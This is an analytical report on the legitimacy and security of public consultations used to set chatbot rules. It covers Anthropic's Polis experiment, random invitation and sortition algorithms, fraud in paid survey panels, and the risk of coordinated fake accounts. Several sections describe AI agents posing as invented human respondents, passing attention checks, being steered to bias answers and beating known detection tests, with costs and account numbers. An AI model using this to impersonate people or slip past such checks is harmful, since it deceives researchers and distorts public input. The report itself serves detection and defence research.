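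Still, participants might well have proposed most of the nine themselves. They include rules against endorsing torture and against threatening the user. The other 12 seeds failed to get in, including two opposing statements on whether the common good or individual liberty should come first, which split the opinion groups. In Gelauff's conversations, too, the opening seeds won majority agreement less often than participants' own statements (70 per cent against 84 per cent). So a convener can use seeds to put an idea to voters, but cannot guarantee its success. Moderation gives the convener more power, because nobody can vote for a statement that has been removed.

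Beltoft and colleagues object more generally that whoever designs a public process must decide who takes part and how to resolve disagreements before any participant has a say, so the participants cannot have authorised those decisions. They do not think this makes such processes worthless, but they ask organisers to be honest about who designs the process, what mandate the designers have and how they are held accountable.

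Huang and colleagues respond to such criticism by disclosing their judgement calls, which they say developers rarely do. They write that reasonable people can disagree with their choices, and say they published them so that others could criticise and improve the method. They also tried to limit their own discretion by using a numerical score, having several people do the merging independently, and changing the public's wording as little as possible.

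In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes transparency from legitimacy, arguing that publishing its rules does not make a company accountable to the people they affect. He had already argued in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that people's acceptance of an AI constitution depends on who frames and ratifies it. In the later paper he criticises the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which he notes does not mention the 2023 experiment. His distinction also applies to that experiment, because its participants could not appeal against a moderator's decision or reject the finished text. But Abiri is more generous to the experiment than his own argument allows, since he calls the public constitution "democratically formed" and does not discuss the screening questions or the deleted statements.

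By publishing both lists, Anthropic made it possible for outsiders to trace the nine seeds, and a convener who expects such checks has a reason to act fairly. But the paper and the blog post give the least information about two of the largest exclusions, the 852 statements removed in moderation and the participants declared invalid.

### A later sample on Polis 2.0

Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill later used these powers quite differently with a sample of about the same size. For *Understanding Americans’ Views on AI*, they recruited over 1,000 Americans by quota and asked them about AI in general, including jobs, surveillance and regulation. They used Polis 2.0, a newer version of the platform.

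| | Anthropic, 2023 | Polis 2.0 study | Median of Gelauff's 119 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 | Over 1,000 | 332 |
| Matched on | Age, gender, income, geography | Age, gender, income, region, race, urban or rural home | Not reported |
| Seed statements | 21 | About 150 | 23 |
| Participants' statements removed | 76% | About 23% | 14% or 30%, depending on the type of conversation |
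| Votes per person | 38 | 77 | 33 |
| Opinion groups | 708 and 386 people | 773 and 273 people | Two groups |

Kroner Dale and colleagues included race in their quotas, which Anthropic could not do. However, their published shares (63 per cent white, 47 per cent non-white) add up to 110 per cent. They also reported that the sample had too few people aged 18 to 24 and slightly too many Democrats. The larger group, which wanted more regulation, contained a higher proportion of Democrats, so a sample with the right balance of parties would probably have shown a somewhat smaller majority for regulation.

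The moderators removed about 300 of some 1,300 statements, a much smaller share than in Anthropic's process. But the organisers wrote about 150 statements themselves, roughly one in eight of those that people could vote on. Participants therefore had more freedom to add topics, but also saw more of the organisers' ideas.

Both studies reported two opinion groups, but this is weak evidence that Americans divide into two groups on AI. Gelauff points out that the standard Polis software always sorts participants into two to five groups, so it cannot produce a single group. About 75 per cent of the conversations he examined ended with two groups.

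## What does inviting people at random protect against?

Anthropic's participants had already signed up to answer surveys, as had those whom several OpenAI grant teams found on Prolific. A lottery instead draws from a list of the population and invites people who may never have thought of taking part. Outsiders would struggle to flood such a process with false accounts, because they cannot easily add an invented person to the list. The lottery gives much less protection once the invitations have gone out, because most people ignore them and the few who reply may be unusual.

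### Why a false account cannot be drawn

Suppose a convener invites 50,000 people at random from a register of 20 million adults, so each adult has a one in 400 chance of being invited. Someone who opens 500 email accounts gains nothing, because the convener draws names from the register. An attacker would need, on average, 400 false entries in the register to get one invited. An association can urge its members to take part, but it can't get them invited.

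This protection relies on what Douceur called a trusted authority, here the office that keeps the register. A register normally lists each resident once, but one person can hold several numbers on a phone network.

Taiwan's government drew phone numbers for its March 2024 assembly on AI and false information. Taiwan had about 29.71 million mobile subscriptions in the first quarter of 2024, according to Taiwan News, and roughly 23.4 million people, or about 127 subscriptions for every 100 people. The average for high-income countries is even higher, at 142, according to ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025).

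Taiwan's government sent 200,000 text invitations, and about 170,000 arrived, according to a Taiwanese official who spoke to British civil servants and consultants in a meeting transcribed on SayIt, an online archive. If every active number had the same chance, about one in 175 received a text. Someone with two phones would then have been twice as likely to be invited as someone with one, and someone with 100 SIM cards would have had a 44 per cent chance of at least one invitation.

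An attacker would have needed a very large number of phone numbers to control the result. Roughly a quarter of the people who volunteered took part, so one seat would have required about 700 numbers on average. A tenth of the seats would have required about 34,000, even if the attacker answered every text. In an open process with 450 honest participants, 50 false accounts would have been enough for the same share. About 5.32 million of Taiwan's phone subscriptions were prepaid, so an attacker could collect numbers without a contract, but the total cost would rise quickly. The attacker would also have needed a person or convincing software to fill each seat in a live discussion on the same Saturday afternoon.

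### Taiwan's assembly of March 2024

The assembly was a deliberative poll, in which participants answer a survey, discuss the subject and then answer the survey again. The Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned it from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants met in groups of about ten on Stanford's online platform, where software moderated the discussions. They discussed how large platforms should use AI against false information and whether the government should regulate the platforms more strictly.

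The figures below come mainly from the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' own report, *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, and a Participedia case record, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024).

| Stage | People | Digital practitioners among them |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent to random numbers | 200,000 | Unknown |
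| Texts delivered | About 170,000 | Unknown |
| Valid replies | 1,760 | 573 |
| Took part on 23 March | 447, in 44 groups | 12 groups |
| Completed both surveys | 436 | 104 |

The ministry sent the texts from 111, a number reserved for the government, so that people would trust them. At least one person wasn't sure and forwarded the message to Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking service, where a volunteer judged it very probably genuine. Among other evidence, the volunteer said that the ministry's public website linked to the same sign-up form. If so, anyone who found the page could have signed up without being drawn. The organisers do not report whether they checked the replies against the numbers they had texted. A one-time code in each message would have prevented uninvited sign-ups.

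The organisers also gave the form to people outside the lottery. They wanted about 50 digital professionals, in five separate groups, and recruited them by sending the survey link to registered digital and news media companies and through online social networks. The ministry called this plan provisional, and the final number of practitioner groups was 12. At ten to a group, that is about 120 people, the number that Audrey Tang, then digital minister, gave in Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. The ministry does not say how many came by each route, but if about 50 came through companies and networks as planned, the other 70 or so presumably answered the text message like everyone else.

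This fits poorly with officials' claims about the assembly. Tang said that stratified random sampling had produced 447 people who matched the population in gender, education, residence and occupation. In the meeting with the British visitors, one speaker called the participants "statistically representative" and said the sampling was at least as rigorous as a poll's. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs also described the participants in different ways. *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly* refers to 450 "everyday citizens", but elsewhere the ministry described the 450 as experts, scholars, citizens, communities and digital professionals.

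The organisers matched participants to the population on gender, age and place of residence, then weighted the answers to correct remaining differences. The claim that participants were representative is reasonable for those three traits, except that nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part. It is wrong for education and occupation. About 88 per cent of those who completed both surveys had a college education or more, far above the share among Taiwanese adults. About 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for 53.6 per cent, the national figure for employees. An online event on AI was likely to attract such people.

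We can roughly check whether the 104 practitioners changed the results by removing them all and making the most unfavourable assumption about their answers. After the discussions, 85.3 per cent of participants agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity. Even if every practitioner had agreed, support among the other 332 people would still have been about 81 per cent. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms was much lower, at 55.6 per cent. Without the practitioners, it could have been anywhere from 42 to 73 per cent, depending on how they answered. The assembly's broad agreements therefore don't depend on this part of the recruitment, but a narrow majority might.

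These details matter more than they would have in the company pilots, because the assembly quickly influenced legislation. According to the speaker in the transcript, its three main suggestions were already in a draft anti-fraud act by the time of the meeting. The speaker also said that legislators and ministers had confidence in the results because the participants were representative.

Meta has run similar exercises, which it calls Community Forums. It held the first with Stanford in 2022, on how to govern the metaverse, its name for shared virtual worlds. At Tang's April 2024 meeting with AI companies, Meta's Max Chen described a later forum on AI, with participants from the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. Much like the Taiwanese participants, they were excited about AI but worried about misinformation, human rights and data privacy. Chen called these concerns "quite universal"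 among democracies but said more evidence was needed.

Chen summarised the forum without saying how many people took part or how Meta recruited them, which makes the agreement between countries hard to interpret. People who accept an invitation to spend hours discussing AI may be more like participants in other countries than like their own neighbours.

### Who replies to an invitation

Taiwan's 1,760 valid replies equalled 0.88 per cent of the texts sent, or about 1 per cent of those delivered. The true response rate to the texts may be lower if some replies came through companies or the public website. Citizens' assemblies typically get response rates of 2 to 5 per cent, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021).

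When few people respond to a random invitation, an organised group can gain far more than its share of seats by getting its members to reply. Suppose 1 per cent of the 200,000 people texted belong to such a group, and 20 per cent of those members reply because their leaders have told them to look out for the message. Everyone else replies at a rate of 0.88 per cent. The group's 2,000 members then send 400 replies and the other 198,000 people send about 1,742, so the group makes up almost 19 per cent of the volunteers. If the convener draws the participants from the volunteers by lot, the group can expect about 83 of the 447 seats, instead of the four or five that its size would justify.

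If a group makes up a share *g* of recipients and replies at rate *r*, while everyone else replies at rate *s*, the group's share of the volunteers is *gr* / (*gr* + (1 − *g*)*s*). A small group's influence grows roughly in proportion to *r*/*s*, which is about 23 in this example. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Group's share of recipients | Group's reply rate | Everyone else's reply rate | Group's share of volunteers | Expected seats out of 447 |
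|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88% | 0.88% | 1% | 4 or 5 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.88% | 18.7% | 83 |
| 1% | 20% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.88% | 2.2% | 10 |

At a response rate of 3.5 per cent, in the middle of the usual range, the same group gets 24 seats. A convener can therefore reduce a group's influence by getting more ordinary people to reply, through payment, reminders or a letter that looks less like a scam.

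Even when few people respond, the lottery makes it hard for organised groups to win many seats. To make up 1 per cent of recipients, a group needs about 1 per cent of the population, which in Taiwan means some 230,000 people. An association with 23,000 members would get about ten seats. A public link to the sign-up form would greatly weaken this protection. If the same association could send its members the link, and a fifth of them used it, it would supply 4,600 volunteers, more than twice the 1,760 who volunteered in Taiwan.

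The same arithmetic applies to self-selection. Digital practitioners made up almost a third of Taiwan's valid replies, which may partly reflect their interest in the subject.

Matching participants on demographic traits corrects this only if the traits correlate with the group's views. If the group's members are spread evenly across ages, genders and regions, they make up 19 per cent of the volunteers in every stratum and still get about 83 seats. If they are instead all men under 40 in northern Taiwan, a stratum with about 8 per cent of the population and so about 36 seats, they make up about three-quarters of its volunteers and can expect 27 seats. Stratification then reduces the group's seats from about 83 to 27, but it leaves only about nine seats for other young men in the north.

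### How conveners choose a panel from the volunteers

Many citizens' assemblies have far fewer seats than Taiwan's and try to match the population on more traits. The convener invites thousands of people at random, asks those who volunteer about their traits, and sets quotas, such as between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40. A computer program then looks for a panel that meets all the quotas, which is hard because some groups, such as university graduates, are usually overrepresented among the volunteers.

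Older programs picked people one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. They usually produced a valid panel, but Flanigan and colleagues found that they left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. These volunteers tended to have many traits that were over-represented in the pool.

In one British case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4 per cent. Under the older program, the volunteer least likely to be selected had a chance of at most 0.03 per cent. The team's own algorithm, Leximin, raised this minimum to 2.6 per cent.

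Leximin makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. It starts with a few valid panels and calculates how often to use each one to give the fairest chances. Then it searches for another valid panel that would make the chances fairer, and repeats the process until no such panel exists. Each panel ends up with a probability, and one panel is drawn at random using these probabilities.

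This method can also limit the organisers' control over who is selected. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers turned Leximin's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and the organisers drew the three digits live with lottery machines. Volunteers could check their own chances by counting how many of the panels included them. They didn't have to trust the organisers not to pick a favourable panel, although the organisers still chose the quotas.

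### Volunteers who misstate their traits

Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a ten-seat assembly on climate policy. In the population, 80 per cent are more concerned about climate change and 20 per cent are less concerned, so the organisers reserve eight seats for the first group and two for the second. But of the 100 people who volunteer, 96 are more concerned and only four are less concerned.

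A concerned volunteer who answers honestly competes with 95 others for eight seats and has about an 8 per cent chance of getting one. By claiming to be less concerned, the same person competes with only four others for two seats, which raises the chance to 40 per cent. If six concerned volunteers did this, they would on average take 1.2 of the two seats meant for the other side. The panel would still appear to match the population perfectly, and the organisers have no way to check what people really think about the climate.

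No selection algorithm can remove this incentive, because filling the quotas from a skewed pool requires giving volunteers unequal chances of selection. But some algorithms make it much worse. Suppose half of a panel must have a degree and half must be worried about AI. The volunteers include worried people without degrees, unworried graduates and many worried graduates, but no unworried people without degrees. Each worried graduate on the panel would have to be balanced by an unworried person without a degree, so worried graduates have no chance of being selected.

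If one of them now falsely claims to be unworried and to have no degree, the others can be chosen, but only on panels that include the liar. Leximin raises the lowest chances of selection above zero, so it selects the liar every time.

A volunteer doesn't need inside knowledge to exploit this. Flanigan and colleagues used data from eight real selections to test a simple strategy in which a volunteer claims, for each trait, the answer that is rarest among volunteers compared with the population. Leximin remained highly vulnerable even when the researchers enlarged the pool by copying it several times. Algorithms that penalised high chances of selection became much less vulnerable as the pool grew, but in all eight cases they left at least one person with no chance of being selected.

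In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks. It divides the highest chance of being selected by the average, divides the average by the lowest, and picks the lottery with the smallest sum. Suppose the average chance is 10 per cent and two lotteries are possible. In the first, chances range from 5 to 20 per cent, so the score is 2 + 2 = 4. In the second, they range from 8 to 40 per cent, so the score is 4 + 1.25 = 5.25. Goldilocks picks the first, while Leximin would pick the second because its lowest chance is higher.

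On one of nine real datasets, Leximin made the highest chance of any volunteer being selected 3.5 times as high as necessary. Under Goldilocks it was only 1.38 times as high as necessary, and the lowest chance was 70 per cent of the best possible. Goldilocks also protects better against organised groups. According to the paper's bounds, if there are enough volunteers with each combination of traits, a conspiracy four times as large can gain at most about twice as much per member. Under Leximin, the gain per member can grow in proportion to the size of the conspiracy.

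*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents a newer method, equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas. Doing this literally would take far too long, so the program counts the valid panels in a way that lets it pick each with equal probability. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. As the pool of volunteers grows, the advantage from lying shrinks about as fast as it could under any algorithm. The outcome is also as unpredictable as the quotas allow, which makes it harder to bribe likely members in advance. Volunteers' chances of selection are less equal than under Leximin, though a variant of the program can correct for this.

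All of these algorithms choose from the people who replied, so they can stop an organised group from taking extra seats only if the quotas include a trait that sets the group apart. Researchers have begun to ask which traits the quotas should include. In two British surveys, *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) asked people which of two imaginary candidates would represent them better, and varied the candidates' party and concern about the climate as well as their age, region and education.

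Quotas on opinion would address the problem more directly than quotas on age or region. If 5 per cent of the population opposed any regulation of AI, such a quota would limit opponents to about 22 of 447 seats, however many of them volunteered. But the convener would need a reliable survey to learn the 5 per cent figure. An organised group could also tell its members to describe themselves as moderates, and the convener couldn't check that claim against an identity document, as it can with age and address.

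## Do paid survey panels keep fake participants out?

The best paid panels currently keep out nearly all automated respondents, while some other sources of survey participants let in many. But researchers have mostly measured cheating by people who want the fee. Someone who wants to change a chatbot's rules can afford to lose money on every answer, so a panel with little cheating for the fee might still fail to stop a deliberate attack.

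### How a panel recruits and checks its members

An opt-in panel company records its members' traits, such as age and income. If a convener orders 1,000 Americans matched to the census, a direct panel such as Prolific fills the places from its own members. A marketplace passes the order to several panels and other suppliers. This fills large orders quickly, but the convener may never learn which company recruited a given participant. Someone who has accounts with two of the suppliers could also answer twice, even if each allows only one account per person.

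Panel companies check both members' accounts and their behaviour over time. Verasight, a US panel company, says its members must have a phone number from a major US carrier and give details that it can match to public records, such as the voter file. It also looks for members who answer from a new location, or whose age or family size changes implausibly between surveys. Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes that promise as under growing threat.

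These checks help to establish that a real person holds the account, but not whether that person or a chatbot is answering today.

### Fraud by people who only want the money

Payment gives people a reason to claim whatever traits a survey requires. Researchers have long run surveys on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how a team led by Litman investigated MTurk accounts with a history of poor answers. The team showed the people using these accounts pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96 per cent gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The team concluded that they were probably people in India, not bots.

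The same respondents said yes more often than no, possibly to qualify for more studies. In a vote on chatbot rules, that habit would distort the result even if nobody meant to steer it. If a tenth of participants agreed with everything, a rule with 70 per cent support among the others would score 73 per cent, and one with 30 per cent support would score 37. Unpopular rules would gain the most, and a convener looking for consensus would overestimate it.

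Survey companies can also cheat their own customers. In April 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against eight people over a conspiracy to bill $10 million for fraudulent survey data. According to the indictment, senior leaders of Op4G, a US market research company with its own panel, decided in 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating answers. One of them, Frank Hayden, has pleaded guilty, as the U.S. Attorney's Office in New Hampshire announced in *Illinois Man Pleads Guilty*. The same office later reported another defendant's guilty plea in *Third Man Pleads Guilty*.

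Academics were among Op4G's customers. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) reports that David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, learned of the charges from a colleague. He had first worked with Op4G more than a decade earlier and had just used it for a meditation survey in a project for the US National Institutes of Health. The indictment covered data sold between 2014 and 2023.

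Op4G was the trusted authority and was itself producing the false answers, so better checks on members would not have helped. A convener that knows its participants only by random ID numbers, as Anthropic did, has little chance of noticing such fraud, although nothing suggests that Anthropic's supplier committed any.

### What an AI respondent could do in 2025

Survey companies and researchers have long relied on attention checks to catch people who are not reading the questions. A check might, for example, tell people to choose a particular option. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to complete tasks by itself, could pass these checks. He gave it 20 checks, 300 times each, with a new invented identity every time. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass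 rate of 99.8 per cent.

The agent also kept its answers consistent with each invented identity. When posing as someone over 65, it reported having children but spending no time at children's sports events, because the children would have grown up. When Westwood set tasks that are easy for a computer but that most people can't do, such as reciting the US Constitution, the agent declined 97.7 per cent of the time.

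The agent was just as easy to bias. In one test, Westwood asked it which country was America's main military rival. Normally 86 per cent of its answers named China, but after he added one sentence telling it never to give answers that reflected badly on China, only 12 per cent did. In another test, he told it to favour one US political party. Its opinions shifted sharply, but the mix of parties it claimed to belong to hardly changed, so weighting the sample by party would not have removed the bias.

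Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. He calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have changed which candidate led, and that 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. He did not add any false responses to the polls themselves. The numbers are small because the margins were narrow, not because AI has any special power. In a poll of 1,599 people, a three-point lead is about 48 people.

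AI mainly makes faking survey participants cheaper. Westwood estimated that completing a typical survey with AI cost about five cents, against a fee of $1.50. He used OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long surpassed, and he regarded his results as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could build.

The 99.8 per cent figure, however, shows only that a model can answer a survey's questions, not that an agent can hold an account on a panel for months. To save time, Westwood had the model produce most of its answers directly, without working through a live survey page. He acknowledged that an attacker would have to create accounts and then get them into the sample. He thought surveys with open enrolment were most at risk and samples drawn from random phone numbers or addresses were probably immune.

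### The dispute over how serious the threat is

In February 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had published Westwood's study, carried an exchange about it. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) extended the concern from opinion surveys to behavioural studies. Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied that there was already evidence of "real and substantial" contamination. They had examined one platform, using typing speed and pasted text as signs of AI use.

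Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that this treated separate problems as one. A person may ask a chatbot for help with a few answers, or give an agent the link to a survey and let it do the rest. It is much harder to run an agent that repeatedly takes part in a panel by itself, because it would have to build up a credible history while the company compared its devices and behaviour with those of other members. They argued that Westwood had shown that an agent could complete a survey, but had never tested whether it could remain in a panel undetected.

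Two of the five authors have ties to Prolific: Andrew Gordon works there and David Rothschild used to advise it. PNAS rejected their letter in May 2026, and they published it themselves. Still, their central distinction is sound, and Westwood's remarks about accounts and sampling support it. They also complained that Westwood and Frederick had counted suspicious answers without first using established methods to discourage AI use, so a careful researcher would see fewer of them.

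They were less fair when they wrote that Westwood "withholds its code". He published the code for generating and analysing the responses and held back only the scripts that enter answers into a survey website, to prevent misuse. But an outsider would need those scripts to test the agent on a real panel, so that question remained unanswered.

### How often AI answers appear

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of panels. It covered 5,200 respondents recruited from ten platforms and used an automated check to look for agents. The check flagged 11 to 16 per cent of respondents on MTurk and 1 per cent or less on every other platform. The flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggests they came from scripted bots rather than modern language models.

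According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a detector built by Prolific caught all 125 surveys completed by AI in a study and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. Prolific also paid for the study, and the 125 AI surveys came from only five systems, each run 25 times. Westwood, who had declined to join the study, pointed out that outsiders cannot test the detector because Prolific has not released it.

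Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) independently checked seven survey platforms for AI agents in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents, then kept the five that best separated the two groups. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6 to 41 per cent across the platforms, compared with 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person. Prolific had the lowest rate, which did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. The samples were small, mostly about 100 respondents per platform, and a person who pasted in an answer could also fail.

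Help from a chatbot is more common than full automation. In 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), and looked for signs that respondents had used a language model for at least one written answer. They suspected this of fewer than 10 per cent of respondents on Prolific and more than 80 per cent on MTurk. When they asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no sign that any of them had.

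In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed AI help directly. They persuaded 408 Prolific members who used ChatGPT every week to share their chat histories and their records of completed studies. The data covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1 per cent of them, and that share did not detectably rise over the period.

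| Study | What the researchers counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as agents | At most 1% on every platform except MTurk | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents suspected of AI help with a written answer | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT supplied part of an answer | 1% | Not studied |

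Much higher figures for Prolific also circulate, but they usually measure something else. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34 per cent said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions, and in Sehgal and colleagues' records, 68 per cent of members had used ChatGPT on at least one study. Both figures count anyone who had done so even once. In the pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution*, 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but people copy text for many reasons.

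A few members did most of the cheating. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 21 people, or 5 per cent of the members, made 64 per cent of the submissions with AI help. Without them, the share of submissions with AI help would have fallen from 1 to 0.4 per cent. A panel that tracked its members across studies could therefore remove most of the problem by finding a few people, but members had little reason to fear being caught. Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the submissions with AI help, including all 60 that they assessed in studies whose instructions had clearly banned such help.

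AI help matters most to a consultation when the AI supplies opinions. In 55 per cent of the submissions with AI help, the AI supplied content for a subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference. About half involved multiple-choice or other fixed formats, which Prolific's optional detector for AI text does not cover. A convener that screened only the written statements would miss AI help with the votes.

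Sehgal and colleagues' estimate could be too low, because three-quarters of these members also used other AI services, or too high, because all of them were regular ChatGPT users. Anyone running a large fraud is also unlikely to volunteer their chat history.

AI answers may especially skew survey results about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked their respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the AI tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. On MTurk, removing suspect respondents cut the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person group's average. Part of this gap could reflect real opinions, since people who let a chatbot fill in their surveys presumably see less wrong with it.

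Still, AI answers are too rare on Prolific to explain why the Collective Dialogues sample had three times the national share of AI enthusiasts. Self-selection among real people is a far more likely cause. Gordon and colleagues similarly found that the quality of human answers varied by type of platform, with direct panels best and marketplaces worst, and that this variation mattered several times more than agents or AI help.

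### How well researchers can detect an AI respondent

Attention checks no longer help much. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) explains that researchers designed such safeguards for people who misread a question or lose interest, not for an opponent who adapts. Newer tests look for differences in how people and programs work. Zhang and colleagues' most effective test analysed typing for signs such as unnaturally fast or regular keystrokes.

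In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), Bleeker and Gotsch hid a number in a video of random black and white dots. People can see the number only because it moves differently from the background. Of 182 Prolific participants, 181 read it correctly, in about 11 seconds on average. Two leading AI models each failed all ten attempts, even after the researchers explained the trick, but both models are now out of date. The test also can't stop a person from reading the number and then letting an AI agent do the rest of the survey.

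No single test is enough to detect AI use in surveys. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents each complete a survey 40 times. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all. The wording of open-ended answers best distinguished agents from people. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) adds that AI use leaves patterns across a respondent's whole set of answers that a reviewer would miss when judging each answer separately.

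Each added test also flags some real people. Suppose 1,000 participants include ten AI agents. A set of tests that catches all ten but wrongly flags 2.4 per cent of the humans will also flag about 24 real people. If the convener removes everyone flagged, about seven in ten of those removed will be genuine participants. Westwood warns that difficult tests may exclude people with less education and those who are not native speakers, groups that a public consultation needs to include.

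Checks also work better when they are kept secret. Zhang and colleagues invited experts to build agents that could get past their survey. The survey's tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the tests. Another designer, who knew every test and could practise, built an agent that always passed the four tests it tried to beat. A convener can publish its checks after a consultation, as Anthropic did with its screening questions, but should not reuse them.

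### Why an attack on a consultation would look different

The undetected agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people about eight, and it cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money from surveys, but a company or campaign trying to influence a chatbot's rules would not need a profit. At a net loss of $5.23 each, 50 false responses would cost about $260, plus whatever the attacker spent on building the agent and obtaining accounts. By comparison, each run of Collective Dialogues cost around $10,000.

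Even that cost may not last. Rilla and colleagues found that freely available models running on their own computer could complete surveys for only the cost of electricity. They conclude that current rates of AI responding are a poor guide to future rates, because cost has been one of the main things deterring cheats.

An average over many studies can also hide an attack on one of them. In a consultation with 1,000 participants, 200 false responses would be a fifth of the total but less than 0.03 per cent of the submissions that Sehgal and colleagues examined.

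The rate of fake replies can change suddenly. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a small health survey that its organisers shared through professional and social media networks in September 2025, expecting about 60 replies. They received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of them. A fraud check after three weeks would have found little cause for concern. The survey did not use a panel, so it shows what can happen when a targeted survey doesn't screen people before they enter.

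A good panel's main defence against fake participants is its enrolment process. Zhang and colleagues examined how the platforms with low failure rates enrol their members, and judged that the procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. An attacker who can build an agent that answers convincingly still needs dozens of accounts, each with its own documents, phone number and history. These checks would not exclude real people who joined the panel on behalf of a campaign.

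The number of accounts an attacker needs also depends on how the panel fills its places. When Sehgal and colleagues opened a separate survey to Prolific members in three countries, 71 per cent of the respondents were British, although Britain had only about a third of the active members. This was partly because the survey opened during the British morning. If places go to whoever is online first, an agent that is always online has an advantage, and 50 accounts might be enough to take 50 of 1,000 places.

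Prolific had about 102,000 active US members at the time. If it had instead invited members at random, and all were equally likely to accept, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 accounts to expect to get the same 50 places. The attacker would have needed fewer if the false accounts always accepted and real members often did not. A convener can ask for random invitations when it places the order. It can also ask for the information that Westwood wants every panel to disclose, including how often the company rechecks its members' identities and how many surveys it lets them take.

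## Can a few coordinated accounts change a Polis result?

A few dozen accounts can keep a popular statement out of a Polis result. In a conversation of 1,000 people, 49 false accounts could push a statement with 90 per cent support below the cut-off that Anthropic used. Getting an unpopular statement into the result usually takes hundreds of accounts, but far fewer if hardly anyone else has voted on it. Polis's maintainers think many attacks would be trivial to detect. That is probably true of crude attacks, but accounts that vote much like ordinary participants would be hard to detect.

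### How Polis sorts people into groups

As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021), the platform keeps votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so the software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement.

Polis then reduces the table to two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. Each participant becomes a point on a map, and people who vote alike appear close together.

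Participants with few votes would bunch in the middle of the map, because Polis fills in their missing votes with averages. To counter this, Polis leaves out most people with fewer than seven votes and moves the others outwards by a factor of √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number the person has voted on. With 275 statements, as in Anthropic's experiment, the factor for someone with seven votes is about 6.3. A false account may therefore need only a few votes to be placed clearly on one side.

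Finally, Polis sorts the points into two to five groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and clearly separated. To keep the display from flickering, it switches to a new number only after that number has come out best four times in a row.

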